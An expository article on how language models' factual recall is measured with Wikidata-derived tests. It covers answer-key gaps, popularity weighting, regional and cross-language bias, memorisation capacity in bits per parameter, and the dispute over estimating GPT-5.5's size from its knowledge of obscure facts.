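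Automatic marking still counts any answer missing from the answer key as wrong. It would reject "France" for Curie, just as PopQA's marking rejected an actual producer of *The Faculty*. WD-Known accepts any object that Wikidata lists, but not correct objects that editors have left out.

Values missing from Wikidata can lower a model's score considerably. Zhang, Reklos and colleagues (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Knowledge Engineering (LLMKE)*, asked GPT-4 which elements various chemical compounds contain. Many of the elements were missing from Wikidata. GPT-4's best F1 score was 84.3% against a key taken directly from the database and 99.8% against a revised key, so nearly all of its apparent errors came from the key. Editors have probably given obscure items less attention, and if so, missing values lower scores on rare facts most. Stored values that are wrong or out of date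 lower scores further.

Wikidata can also lack whole items, and no method of sampling from it can include those items in a test. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, had GPT-5.1 list facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then about each thing named in those facts, and so on until they had 1.6 million entries. In a random sample of 1,000 entries, 36.8% had no counterpart in Wikidata, and web searches confirmed that 90.5% of these were real.

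### How the weights set the overall score

A model's overall score depends on how much each group of facts counts. With *w* for a group's weight and *a* for the model's accuracy on it, the score is

*S* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + *w*₃*a*₃

where the weights add up to 1. The numbers in the following example are invented. A database contains 100 common items, 900 middling ones and 9,000 rare ones, with one question about each. The common items receive 60% of all page views, the middling ones 30% and the rare ones 10%. The model's accuracy in each group is fixed.

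| Group | Accuracy | Share of items | Points added | Share of page views | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 1% | 0.9 | 60% | 54 |
| Middling | 50% | 9% | 4.5 | 30% | 15 |
| Rare | 10% | 90% | 9.0 | 10% | 1 |
| Overall score | | | **14.4%** | | **70%** |

Both scores are correct, but they weight items differently. The model correctly answers 14.4% of questions about items picked at random from the database, and it would answer 70% correctly if people asked about things as often as they read about them on Wikipedia. A researcher filling gaps in the database needs the first figure, while a company answering the public's questions needs something closer to the second.

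The weights can also change which model scores higher. Suppose a second model gets 95% of the common questions right, 50% of the middling ones and 5% of the rare ones. It scores lower than the first model when every item counts equally (about 10%) but higher when items are weighted by page views (72.5%).

Real page views can be even more concentrated. Braslavski and colleagues found that 81 of English Wikipedia's 40,914 river articles receive a third of all river article views. For car models, the 267 most viewed of 7,347 articles receive a third of the views. Wikidata has 426,449 rivers, so weighting by English page views leaves out the roughly 90% that have no English article.

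WD-Known weights subjects equally within a relation, but it includes at most 100,000 subjects per relation, so a relation with millions of facts contributes no more than one with 100,000.

### Balancing facts by region in DLAMA

A random sample also reproduces any regional imbalance in its source. Keleg and Magdy examined 26 of LAMA's relations and found that 63.6% of the facts concerned people or places from 21 Western countries. In T-REx the share was 57.1%. They attribute the skew to matching facts with English Wikipedia, and suggest that LAMA's one-token rule made it worse. In mLAMA, the multilingual version of LAMA, French is the right answer to 60% of the questions about a person's native language.

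DLAMA uses countries as a stand-in for cultures. Each of its three contrast sets pairs the same 21 Western countries with a different group, either 22 Arab, 13 East and Southeast Asian or 12 South American countries. For each of 20 relations, a program retrieves facts about people, works and places from these countries. It ranks the facts by the size of the subject's longest Wikipedia article in the relevant languages (Arabic, English and French for Arab countries) and takes up to 1,000 facts from each of the two groups.

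Keleg and Magdy use article length as a sign of reliability, reasoning that people who write a long article also care whether it is accurate. They preferred length to page views because it lets subjects from underrepresented groups rank higher. Selecting by length makes DLAMA mainly a test of well-documented subjects, unlike WD-Known. DLAMA can also miss subjects of local importance, because it keeps only facts that have labels in both of a set's two languages.

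DLAMA accepts answers at different levels of detail. For example, Wikidata gives Donald Trump's birthplace as Jamaica Hospital Medical Center, and DLAMA also accepts Queens, New York City, New York State and the United States.

The three sets contain 78,259 facts in total. Keleg and Magdy tested the multilingual mBERT and four single-language models: BERT for English, arBERT for Arabic, KyKim for Korean and BETO for Spanish. Each model chose from a list of the relation's possible answers.

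| Contrast set | Model | Prompt language | Non-Western facts | Western facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab–West | mBERT | Arabic | 13.7% | 15.1% |
| | mBERT | English | 21.2% | 37.7% |
| | arBERT | Arabic | 33.6% | 23.0% |
| | BERT | English | 27.5% | 31.3% |
| Asia–West | mBERT | Korean | 16.4% | 28.5% |
| | mBERT | English | 33.0% | 39.9% |
| | KyKim | Korean | 22.1% | 19.5% |
| | BERT | English | 38.3% | 31.9% |
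| South America–West | mBERT | Spanish | 25.4% | 33.8% |
| | mBERT | English | 27.0% | 37.6% |
| | BETO | Spanish | 16.0% | 26.5% |
| | BERT | English | 26.9% | 31.3% |

mBERT did better on Western facts in all six comparisons, whatever the language of the prompt. The Arabic and Korean models did better on facts from their own part of the world. BETO did not, but "Western" includes Spain here, so both sides of its set contain Spanish-speaking countries.

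English BERT's higher score on Asian facts comes mostly from one relation, country of origin. BERT tends to predict "Japan" as a work's country of origin, which is right for 79.7% of the Asian questions and 4.3% of the Western ones. Without that relation, its lead on Asian facts shrinks from 6.4 points to about 1. KyKim's lead similarly depends on the native language relation, for which it predicts "Korean" too often. Without that relation, its lead falls from 2.6 points to about 0.3.

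Including the same number of facts from each region does not make the regions equally difficult. Arabic is an official language of all 22 Arab countries in the set, so a model that always answers "Arabic" gets every official-language question about them right. Comparing regions still helps reveal such default answers, because one that is correct for one region is usually wrong for the other.

The Arabic results offer better evidence that a model knows more about its own region. arBERT chose the right capital for 21 of 22 Arab countries, and English BERT for 8. For 19 Western countries, arBERT got 15 right and BERT 16. The samples are small, and BERT may also be worse at scoring Arab names because it splits them into more tokens. Still, a model could not produce this pattern by giving a default answer, since each capital is right for only one country.

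### Rivers, disasters and cars in two languages

DLAMA balances regions but relies on article length for popularity. For RiDiC, Braslavski and colleagues tried to control both. They chose 1,000 each of rivers, natural disasters and car models, and sampled evenly across continents where they could, though Africa has almost no car models in Wikidata and few recorded disasters. They also divided each category into three popularity tiers (head, torso and tail), each with a third of the category's English page views in 2024. The Yangtze is in the head, for example, and the River Yare in the tail. Because they excluded very short articles, even their tail is less obscure than a random sample of Wikidata.

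They asked GPT-5 and two smaller models to write about each item. Another language model then split each response into about 20 to 35 facts and checked them against Wikipedia. The score is the share of those facts that Wikipedia supports. A model can therefore raise its score by leaving out what it doesn't know, which it can't do when a question asks for a particular fact.

| Model and category | English, head | English, tail | Chinese, head | Chinese, tail |
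|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, rivers | 74% | 50% | 50% | 35% |
| GPT-5, disasters | 88% | 63% | 45% | 39% |
| GPT-5, cars | 77% | 63% | 45% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B, rivers | 58% | 25% | 39% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B, disasters | 72% | 43% | 48% | 27% |
| Llama 3 8B, cars | 53% | 32% | 33% | 18% |

Each tier has a third of the page views, so the plain average of the three tier scores roughly estimates a score weighted by page views. For GPT-5 on rivers in English, this estimate is 62%, compared with 55% when every sampled river counts equally. For Llama, it is 42%, compared with 31%. Counting all rivers with an English article equally would give even lower scores, because the sample includes every river in the head but only a small part of the tail.

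Braslavski and colleagues found no clear regional bias. For example, GPT-5 scored 55% on African rivers and 45% on European ones in English. But continents are large, and the researchers note that differences between countries may matter more.

The models scored much lower in Chinese, but the automatic checker exaggerates the difference. When Braslavski and colleagues translated a set of human-checked English facts into Chinese, the checker marked 53.9% of them as supported, compared with 61.7% for people. This 7.8-point error is less than half of GPT-5's 17-point drop on rivers, from 55% to 38%. The error may be larger in practice, because the translated test included full English articles, while Chinese Wikipedia often has less text to check against.

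### Facts that are rare only in English

RiDiC's tiers reflect what readers of English look up. English and Chinese page views have a correlation of 0.62 for rivers and 0.60 for cars, but only 0.16 for natural disasters, so a disaster in the English tail may be familiar to readers of Chinese. This may be one reason GPT-5's scores on disasters fell by 25 points from head to tail in English but by only 6 in Chinese.

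Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt in German versions of films. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) uses him as an example because he had an article in German Wikipedia but in none of the 11 other language editions compared. Many Germans have heard his voice, but a test builder who relied on English page views would leave him out, and one who counted sitelinks would place him in the long tail.

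Goldman and colleagues wrote 384 questions from articles that existed in only one of the 12 languages and translated each question into the other 11. Gemini 2.0 Pro, the best of eight models overall, was right in both the original language and the language being tested in 41.6% of cases. When it was right in the original language, it was also right in the language being tested 65.0% of the time. It therefore answered about 64% of the questions correctly in their original language. Answers carried over best between languages with the same script. All of Gemini's correct answers in German carried over to Indonesian, but only 23.5% of those in Portuguese carried over to Japanese.

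A model may have read a fact in a language even if there is no article in that language. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) addresses this by removing Persian text about the tested subjects from a model's training data. The model could then use some of what it had learned in English to answer in Persian, but not most of it.

English Wikipedia can also lack a fact when it has an article on the subject. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, compared French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Bengali Wikipedia articles with their English counterparts and produced about 12,000 questions on facts that the English articles lacked. They used the questions to test how models read documents, not what models remember, but the missing facts show that language editions can differ greatly in what they contain about a subject, which page views don't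 measure.

Models do not always answer best in the local language. GPT-3.5 answered 33.1% of Keleg and Magdy's twin-city questions about Western cities correctly in English but only 5.6% in Arabic. In *Do You Know About My Nation?*, Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) found that models often answered questions about a culture better in English than in its main language. In contrast, *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) reports that GPT and Gemini models consistently answered better in a question's original language than in English translation. The results may differ partly because the papers tested different facts, since English text covers some national facts thoroughly and others hardly at all.

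DLAMA cannot fully separate the language of a question from the region it concerns, because its Western and non-Western sides contain different facts. *NaijaFacts* (2026) keeps the question and its five translations the same and changes only the country. Its answers about Nigeria come from the country's statistical office, so they do not depend on what Wikidata's editors have entered.

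## Training models on Wikidata to see how much they can store

When a model gets a question about an obscure river wrong, the fact may have been missing from its training text, or the model may have been trained on it without storing it. Testing a finished model usually can't show which happened, because few developers release their training text. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model on a known list of facts and then testing it on them.

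### Further training on 46 million triples

In *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, He, Wang and Wang (2024) took four models already trained on ordinary text and trained them further on Wikidata. They started from a January 2022 copy without web addresses, images, coordinates or subjects that lack a Wikipedia page. Where a subject had several objects for the same relation, they kept one at random. This left 46 million triples with 2,157 relations, more than 50 times as many relations as in LAMA. The triples contain 10.5 million different entities (subjects and objects).

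A typical prompt was "Subject: Palaeontological Museum, Munich. Relation: architect. Object:", and the correct answer was "Leonhard Romeis". All 2,157 relations used the same format, so none needed its own template.

The models were Google's T5-base and T5-large, with about 220 million and 770 million parameters (weights), and the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. In each round of training, or epoch, the program used only 30% of the triples and favoured those that were hardest for the model. In a trial on 426,000 triples, T5-base needed 32,000 training steps to get about 95% of them right, down from about 50,000 without this selection.

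He and colleagues trained the T5 models on the full set for 50 epochs and the Llama models for 20. Each epoch covered 30% of the triples, so each triple was presented an average of 15 times to T5 and 6 times to Llama, with hard triples presented more often. They then tested the models on 10,000 of the training triples, using an F1 score that gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the one in the triple. Llama 2 13B scored 81.6% and T5-large 63.1%. Larger models learned faster and retained more, although the 13-billion-parameter Llama was only slightly ahead of the 7-billion-parameter one.

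All the test facts were in the training data, so missing facts cannot explain any of the errors. But a perfect score was probably impossible because the prompts used names, and several items can share a name.

### Popular and rare entities and relations

To compare common and rare facts, He and colleagues counted how often each entity and relation occurs in the 46 million triples. They called the top 5% popular and the bottom 15% long-tail, and sampled triples from each group:

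| Group | Selection | Triples tested |
|---|---|---|
| Popular entities | Top 5% of entities | 1,000 |
| Rare entities | Bottom 15% of entities | 1,000 |
| Popular relations | Top 5% of relations | 1,000 |
| Rare relations | Bottom 15% of relations | 663 |

The rare-relation group is smaller because the bottom 15% of relations, 323 in all, have only 663 triples between them, or about two each. The top 5%, about 108 relations, accounts for 40.8 million triples, or 89% of the data. Rare entities are much more plentiful, with more than 4 million occurring only once or twice.

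All four models did better on the popular groups than on the rare ones. Llama 2 13B did not do significantly better than Llama 2 7B in any group. T5-large did better than T5-base on both popular and rare facts, with an especially large lead on rare relations. He and colleagues plotted these results as curves and did not list the final scores for each group.

"Rare" here describes how often a name or relation occurs in the database, whereas in PopQA it describes how few people read about it. The program presented rare facts at least as often as others, and more often when they were hard for the model. Too little repetition of the facts themselves therefore can't explain the gap.

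Guessing is probably part of the explanation. One triple in the popular-relation group lists Linlithgow Burgh Halls as an instance of a town hall, which a model could infer from the name and from millions of other "instance of" triples. A triple in the rare-relation group gives the external auditor of an Australian government department. The training data contained hardly any other triples with that relation, so the model had almost no examples of what kind of answer to give.

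### Reworded questions, missing facts and inference

A model trained only to complete triples might be unable to answer an ordinary question about the same fact. He and colleagues tested this by briefly training each model on 11,400 PopQA questions and testing it on the other 2,900. Models that had learned the triples did considerably better than the original models, and those that had memorised more triples generally did better still. The comparison is fair because both sets of models trained on the same questions, so they had the same chance to learn PopQA's format and common answers.

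The results for facts absent from the training triples were weaker. The researchers tested the models on the 350 missing facts from Veseli and colleagues' human check, such as the headquarters location of Tidö Castle in Sweden. Training on Wikidata raised the scores somewhat, but they did not keep rising as the models memorised more. The Llama models did worse than the smaller T5 models. Some of the initial gain may come from the prompt format, because the original models received ordinary sentences or questions while the trained ones received prompts in the format used in their training.

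To test inverse reasoning, He and colleagues chose seven pairs of relations, such as "father" and "child", and took 150 triples for each. The models had learned each triple in one direction and had to answer in the other. Scores on these reversed questions barely improved, even as the models got better at the original direction. But several of these relations give a fair question in only one direction. For example, a model asked what Uganda contains has to name one particular town out of many.

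The models did better on tests of combining two facts, such as working out a person's country of birth from their birthplace and the country it is in. Training on the triples improved scores on eight rules of this kind, but after a certain point further memorisation did not help. Countries are easy to guess from names, so the improvement is not clear evidence that the models combined the two facts.

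### Counting how many facts fit

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, mostly trained models from scratch, which rules out any help from earlier training. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could be trained on while still learning at least 95% of them word for word. Most of their facts came from a commercial table of 10 million Chinese companies, with fields such as founding date, legal representative and longitude. They repeated the main experiment on Wikidata.

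Capacity rose linearly with model size. A line fitted to models with up to 38 million parameters predicted the capacity of one with 308 million. The parameter counts exclude embeddings, which convert tokens into lists of numbers.

The effect of repetition followed a curve that flattens out:

*C* = *C*\* − α e^(−β*E*)

Here *C* is the capacity after *E* epochs (passes over all the facts), *C*\* is the limit it approaches, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. Models could store hardly any facts to the 95% standard in fewer than about 35 epochs, and the gains levelled off at around 1,000. When the researchers gave a model 10% more facts than *C*\*, it still fell short of the standard after 3,000 epochs.

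For Wikidata, Lu and colleagues trained each model for 100 passes over the data and extrapolated the linear trend to 15 billion triples. They estimated that storing them all would take 1,000 billion parameters, or about 67 per triple. The largest model they trained had less than 1/3,000 as many parameters.

Some of the facts counted as stored could be guesses. One model with half a billion parameters learned all 4.3 million of its training facts, then correctly answered 30% of questions about companies that were not in its training data. Many company names include a place or a type of business, which can help a model guess the longitude or the registered capital.

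In the same study, learning both a company's registration number from its name and its name from the number took about as much capacity as learning two unrelated facts. The models apparently stored each direction separately.

### Bits of knowledge per parameter

Measuring storage in bits gives more weight to facts with more possible values, so a person's passport number counts for more than their gender. Counting facts would treat the two as equal. A fact with *D* equally likely values takes log₂ *D* bits, so one with 1,024 values takes 10 bits.

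Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented biographies so that they would know the number of bits exactly. Each person has a random birth date (67,200 possibilities), birth city (200), university (300), major (100) and employer (263), as well as one of two pronouns. The employer determines the city the person works in, which therefore adds no information. The total for each person, excluding the name, is

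log₂(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47.6 bits

A model may have learned only part of this, so Allen-Zhu and Li subtract whatever uncertainty remains. With *N* people and *P* parameters, the number of bits stored per parameter is

*R* = [*N* log₂(*N*₀ / e^*p*₁) + *N* log₂(*S*₀ / e^*p*₂)] / *P*

*N*₀ is the number of possible names, 160 million, and *S*₀ is the number of possible combinations of details, the product in the previous formula. The losses *p*₁ and *p*₂ measure the model's uncertainty about names and details. If the model assigns a probability of 1 to every correct detail, *p*₂ is 0 and each person contributes the full 47.6 bits. If it assigns the same probability to all combinations, e^*p*₂ equals *S*₀ and the details contribute nothing.

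Models with between 1 million and half a billion parameters stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. Several model designs reached about 2 bits. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 after training barely changed the capacity, but storing it in 4 bits cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

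The higher estimate, 3.6 bits per parameter, comes from Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained small models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each string 704. They then measured how many bits the trained model's predictions saved in encoding the strings. A model with 6.86 million parameters saved about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 strings.

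Random strings are not facts, and the models trained on them were not asked any questions. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) also treats memorising facts and memorising exact text as different things. Training was also much longer, as each string in a set of 100,000 would have been presented about 20,000 times, compared with 1,000 times for each biography. Every token of a random string counts towards the total, while Allen-Zhu and Li count only names and details, although their models also had to learn the surrounding sentences.

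Even for random data, the number of bits a model stores per parameter depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues with a different family of models and obtained about 0.8 bits per parameter. This is the most the models stored in those runs, and they might be able to store more.

### The arithmetic for all of Wikidata

These figures allow a rough check on the estimate of 1,000 billion parameters:

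parameters needed = number of facts × bits per fact / bits per parameter

Any figure for the number of bits per fact is an assumption. Picking one object out of all 123 million Wikidata entries takes about 27 bits, but most relations have far fewer plausible objects and so need fewer bits. Ten bits is close to the 9 needed for a founding year and to the average for a detail in the invented biographies.

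The number of facts is also uncertain. Lu and colleagues used 15 billion, but that is the size of the query database, which includes much more than facts. In a July 2023 count by Wikimedia (2023), labels made up 5.3% of the triples, descriptions 19.1% and aliases 1.2%. Many of the rest hold qualifiers and references, or repeat a statement in a second form. In early 2025 Wikidata had only about 1.65 billion statements, roughly 14 per item.

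The table gives the parameters needed, in billions:

| Facts and bits per fact | 1 bit per parameter (100 presentations) | 2 bits per parameter (1,000 presentations) | 3.6 bits per parameter (random strings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 billion, 27 bits | 405 | 203 | 113 |
| 15 billion, 10 bits | 150 | 75 | 42 |
| 1.65 billion, 27 bits | 45 | 22 | 12 |
| 1.65 billion, 10 bits | 17 | 8 | 5 |

The column for 100 presentations is the fairest comparison with the estimate by Lu and colleagues, which assumed 100 passes. It gives 150 to 405 billion parameters for 15 billion triples, so their estimate is 2.5 to 7 times higher.

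Several things could explain this gap. The calculation in bits counts partial knowledge that narrows down an answer, but the 95% standard doesn't. A model trained on Wikidata also has to learn to spell millions of names, many of which occur only once or twice, whereas the biographies reuse the same few hundred cities, universities and employers. A model can't reliably answer some Wikidata prompts because different entities share a name. The relationship may also not stay linear over a 3,000-fold extrapolation. Leaving out the embeddings doesn't explain the gap, because it makes the capacity per parameter look higher, not lower.

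Correcting the number of facts matters more than any of these. On the same line, 1.65 billion statements would need about 110 billion parameters, fewer than BLOOM-176B had in 2022. If each prompt and answer takes about 30 tokens, 100 passes would take 5 trillion tokens, a third of the 15 trillion that Morris and colleagues give as the training data for a recent model with 8 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues concluded that storing all public facts in a model was almost implausible. Their own results suggest that storing Wikidata's statements alone would be expensive but possible, at least for a model that learned nothing else.

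The arithmetic also helps to explain the results on 46 million triples. Picking one of 10.5 million entities takes at most about 23 bits for each triple, so the whole set needs roughly 1.1 billion bits, not counting the spelling of names. At 2 bits per parameter, T5-base could hold only about 0.4 billion bits. Llama 2 13B could hold 13 billion even at 1 bit per parameter, so it probably had enough space but saw the triples too few times in training.

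### From lists of triples to ordinary text

Ordinary models share some of these limits. They need repetition, and learning frequent facts leaves them knowing fewer rare ones. When Lu and colleagues presented one type of fact more often than another, the model memorised more of the first and less of the second. The order of training mattered even more. A model that could have learned 76% of a set of book authors got none of them correct after further training on company longitudes. Ordinary training mixes subjects much more thoroughly, so the loss is probably milder, but a rare fact that appears only early in training has no later repetition to restore it.

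The capacity figures do not carry over so easily to ordinary models, which also have to learn grammar, reasoning and much else with the same parameters. Lu and colleagues found that training a model to classify product reviews or judge whether one sentence follows from another reduced the number of facts it memorised.

Ordinary text also states facts in varied ways, which can help models answer questions about them. When models were trained on a single biography of each invented person, with fixed wording, they could reproduce the text but answer almost no questions about it, even after practice on questions about other people. With many versions of each biography, they could answer most of the questions. Thousands of writers have mentioned Uganda's capital in their own words, while the founding year of a small contest may appear in one sentence that other sites copy. A model could store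 that sentence and still fail to answer a direct question about it.

In the test that comes closest to the unequal rates at which facts appear in real text, Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with what they call junk. The useful biographies made up an eighth of the training text, and each fact in them appeared 100 times. The junk described 100 million other invented people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn much about them. The model's capacity for useful facts fell to about a twentieth of what it had been without the junk. A model with 7 billion parameters would have room for about 35 million ten-bit facts instead of 700 million. When each useful fact appeared 1,000 times, most of the loss disappeared.

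When the other seven-eighths instead repeated biographies of just 1,000 people, capacity did not fall. Repeating famous facts many times therefore seems to do little harm, while large numbers of facts that each appear once or twice make moderately rare ones harder to learn. The "junk" here closely resembles the long tail of Wikidata. Adding a marker similar to a website's name at the start of each useful biography reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold, so the loss also depends on whether the model can distinguish useful sources from the rest.

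The number of rare facts a model retains thus depends on the mix and labelling of its training text as well as on its size. This complicates estimating a model's number of parameters from its answers. Li makes such an estimate, citing 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the theoretical link between the two.

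## Incompressible Knowledge Probes and rare facts as a measure of model size

Companies do not publish the parameter counts of the leading commercial models. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li tries to estimate them from the obscure facts a model can state. Each parameter holds only a few bits, so a model needs more parameters to store more facts. Better training can make a small model much better at algebra, because one method solves many equations. But knowing when one university opened doesn't help a model know when another did, so Li calls such facts incompressible.

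Li got the idea from asking each new model about the USTC Hackergame over three years and seeing later ones answer correctly. Li published two versions of the resulting paper in 2026. The first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has about 9.7 trillion parameters and drew detailed criticism. The second lowered the estimate to about 4.7 trillion. The results below come from the second version, except when discussing the dispute over the first.

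### Seven levels of obscurity

The test has 1,400 questions, 200 at each of seven levels. Of these, 557 come from Wikidata, and the largest group of Wikidata questions asks when a university, journal, museum, bridge, sports club or town was founded. Another 345 name a computer scientist and ask for that person's research field and a piece of evidence, such as a paper or a colleague. GPT-5 wrote 401 questions, and Li added 97 by hand or from earlier versions of the test.

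Li used six reference models of increasing size to sort the questions into seven levels. A question belongs to level 4, for example, if the level-4 model answers it correctly and the level-3 model does not. Level 7 holds the questions that none of the six could answer. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller reference model got them right and a larger one got them wrong, which usually meant the question was ambiguous.

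| Level | Reference model | Parameters (billions) | From GPT-5 | From Wikidata | On computer scientists | Added by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.5 | 166 | 6 | 0 | 28 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 | 152 | 5 | 0 | 43 |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 32 | 51 | 94 | 35 | 20 |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 235 | 32 | 111 | 51 | 6 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | About 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not published | 0 | 141 | 59 | 0 |
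| 7 | None | | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The Wikidata questions range from level 1 to level 7. They include the capital of Norway (Oslo) at level 1, the founding year of Hunan Normal University (1938) at level 3, the founding year of the town of Eliot in Maine (1810) at level 5, and the country where Tadekho Hill lies (Canada) at level 7.

None of GPT-5's questions reached level 5. It could supply answers only for facts it had stored, and it mostly chose facts that much smaller models had stored too. It could have asked which country an obscure hill is in without knowing the answer, but the question would then have had no answer key. Wikidata records both the hill and its country, so it can supply the question and the answer.

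### What the sorting builds in

Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 94% on level 6, while GPT-5.5 scores 67%. Level 6 consists of questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly when Li sorted them, so the gap is not evidence that it knows more than GPT-5.5. Other Gemini 3 models share some of this advantage, so Li leaves the whole family out of the main list of size estimates. The sorting is also inexact, since Gemini 3.1 Pro should score zero on level 7 but scores 11%.

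The other five reference models are among the 93 open models that Li used to relate scores to size. To check whether this distorted the result, Li left out one model at a time and predicted its size from the rest, and the fit was almost as good. But this removes a reference model only from the calculation, and the model was still used to choose the questions.

The sorting also largely determines how fast scores rise with size. Ideally, a reference model answers everything up to its own level and nothing above it, so the level-1 model should score one-seventh and the level-5 model five-sevenths, a difference of 57 percentage points. The level-5 model, Kimi K2.5, is about 2,000 times (3.3 powers of ten) as large as the level-1 model, the smallest Qwen. The expected rise is therefore about 17 points per tenfold increase in size, and Li reports 15.9 for the open models as a whole. The figure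 would have been different with other reference models or an uneven number of questions per level, so it describes this test and is not a general law of how knowledge grows.

The real test of the method, however, is how closely the other 88 open models follow the same line, because the sorting does not force them onto it.

### From a score to a parameter count

A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or a refusal earns nothing. Naming a computer scientist's field without any evidence earns half a point. The overall score *A* is the plain average of the scores for the seven levels. Li removed 89 questions with ambiguous names or wrong answers, leaving 1,311, and fitted a straight line to the scores of the 93 open models:

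*A* = 0.159 × log₁₀(*N*) + 0.242

Here *N* is the number of parameters in billions. The models range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and the fit has an R² of 0.910, meaning that size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. To estimate an unknown size, Li turns the equation round:

*N* = 10^((*A* − 0.242) / 0.159)

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. Subtracting 0.242 from 0.826 and dividing by 0.159 gives 3.67. Ten to the power of 3.67 is about 4,700, so the estimate is 4,700 billion parameters, or 4.7 trillion. Li's 90% range is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

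The range is wide because small differences in score correspond to large differences in size. One extra percentage point raises the estimate by about 16%, and five extra points double it. When Li predicted the size of each open model from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.48. The estimate was within a factor of two for 72% of the models and within a factor of three for 86%.

These figures may make the fit look somewhat better than it is. Li left out open models that refused an extreme number of questions or whose recall had suffered from later training. In a separate analysis of 100 open models, size alone gives an R² of only 0.81. At a trillion parameters and above, the line is based on only a few Kimi models, at about one trillion, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 1.6 trillion. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is well above 1.6 trillion.

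The scores by level show where the test separates models and where it doesn't:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M | 0.36 | 82% | 54% | 13% | 11% | 13% | 8% | 18% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 | 98% | 97% | 31% | 11% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 | 98% | 99% | 84% | 71% | 30% | 10% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 | 99% | 99% | 96% | 89% | 64% | 23% | 10% |
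| Claude Fable 5 | Not published | 99% | 99% | 99% | 94% | 91% | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not published | 100% | 100% | 99% | 96% | 95% | 67% | 20% |

Most of the difference in scores between larger and smaller models comes from levels 3 to 5. A tenfold increase in model size adds 30 points on level 4, compared with about 2 on level 7.

The best models score between 22% and 28% on level 7, but these scores overstate what they have stored. SmolLM2 360M, a tiny model that fails almost half of the level-2 questions, scores 18% on level 7, nearly as much as GPT-5.5. SmolLM2 refused hardly any of the level-7 questions, whereas Qwen 2.5 7B refused about four in five and scored zero. Li accepts that lucky or half-informed guesses account for part of the level-7 scores, and that at least nine of the questions are too easy for that level.

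### The dispute over GPT-5.5

In *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan reran the code behind the first version of Li's paper. They found that its estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters depended heavily on a scoring rule that Li reported not using.

The first version deducted a point for every wrong answer, so a model that guessed badly could have a negative score on a level. According to the paper, these negative scores were kept, but the code set them to zero. For example, a small model that got 10 of 200 hard questions right, got 150 wrong and refused 40 should have scored (10 − 150) / 200 = −0.70, but the code would have recorded 0.

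Small models guess more than large ones, so the floor raised their scores most. For models with fewer than a billion parameters, Sturgeon and Chan found overall scores of about 0.05 with the floor and −0.39 without it. For models with more than 500 billion, the scores were 0.57 with the floor and 0.51 without it. The floor flattened the line by narrowing the gap between small and large models, so the same gain in score corresponded to a larger increase in estimated size. An extra 0.1 multiplied the estimated size by 4.8 with the floor and by 2.3 without it.

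Sturgeon and Chan also removed 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, 45 of them from Wikidata. With both changes, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They took the difference as evidence that the method was unreliable for such models, and did not offer the new estimate as GPT-5.5's true size.

Their version does not clearly estimate model size better than Li's first version. Removing the floor lowered the R² from 0.917 to 0.815. Kimi K2.5 has about 1.04 trillion parameters. Li's first version estimated 3.1 trillion, about three times the actual size, and theirs estimated 0.68 trillion, about a third too low. Both came close for DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, with estimates of 589 billion from Li's first version and 564 billion from theirs.

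Li's reply accepted the criticism. Li had produced the paper, code and data with AI agents in about four days and published them without outside review. The reply gives estimates for GPT-5.5 under different scoring rules, with the line fitted either to all open models or only to mixture-of-experts models, which use just part of their parameters for each token:

| Deduction for a wrong answer | Floor at zero | All open models | Mixture-of-experts only |
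|---|---|---|---|
| None | Makes no difference | 7.6 trillion | 10.4 trillion |
| Half a point | Yes | 8.3 trillion | 8.4 trillion |
| Half a point | No | 3.1 trillion | 4.2 trillion |
| One point | Yes | 8.8 trillion | 7.8 trillion |
| One point | No | 1.9 trillion | 2.6 trillion |

The choice of questions mattered just as much. The first version's scoring put Gemini 3.1 Pro at about 41 trillion parameters on the full test and about 163 trillion on the Wikidata questions alone. Using the model to help set level 6 inflated both figures, but the fourfold difference comes entirely from which questions Li counted. Li concluded that "no single point estimate is honest" and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

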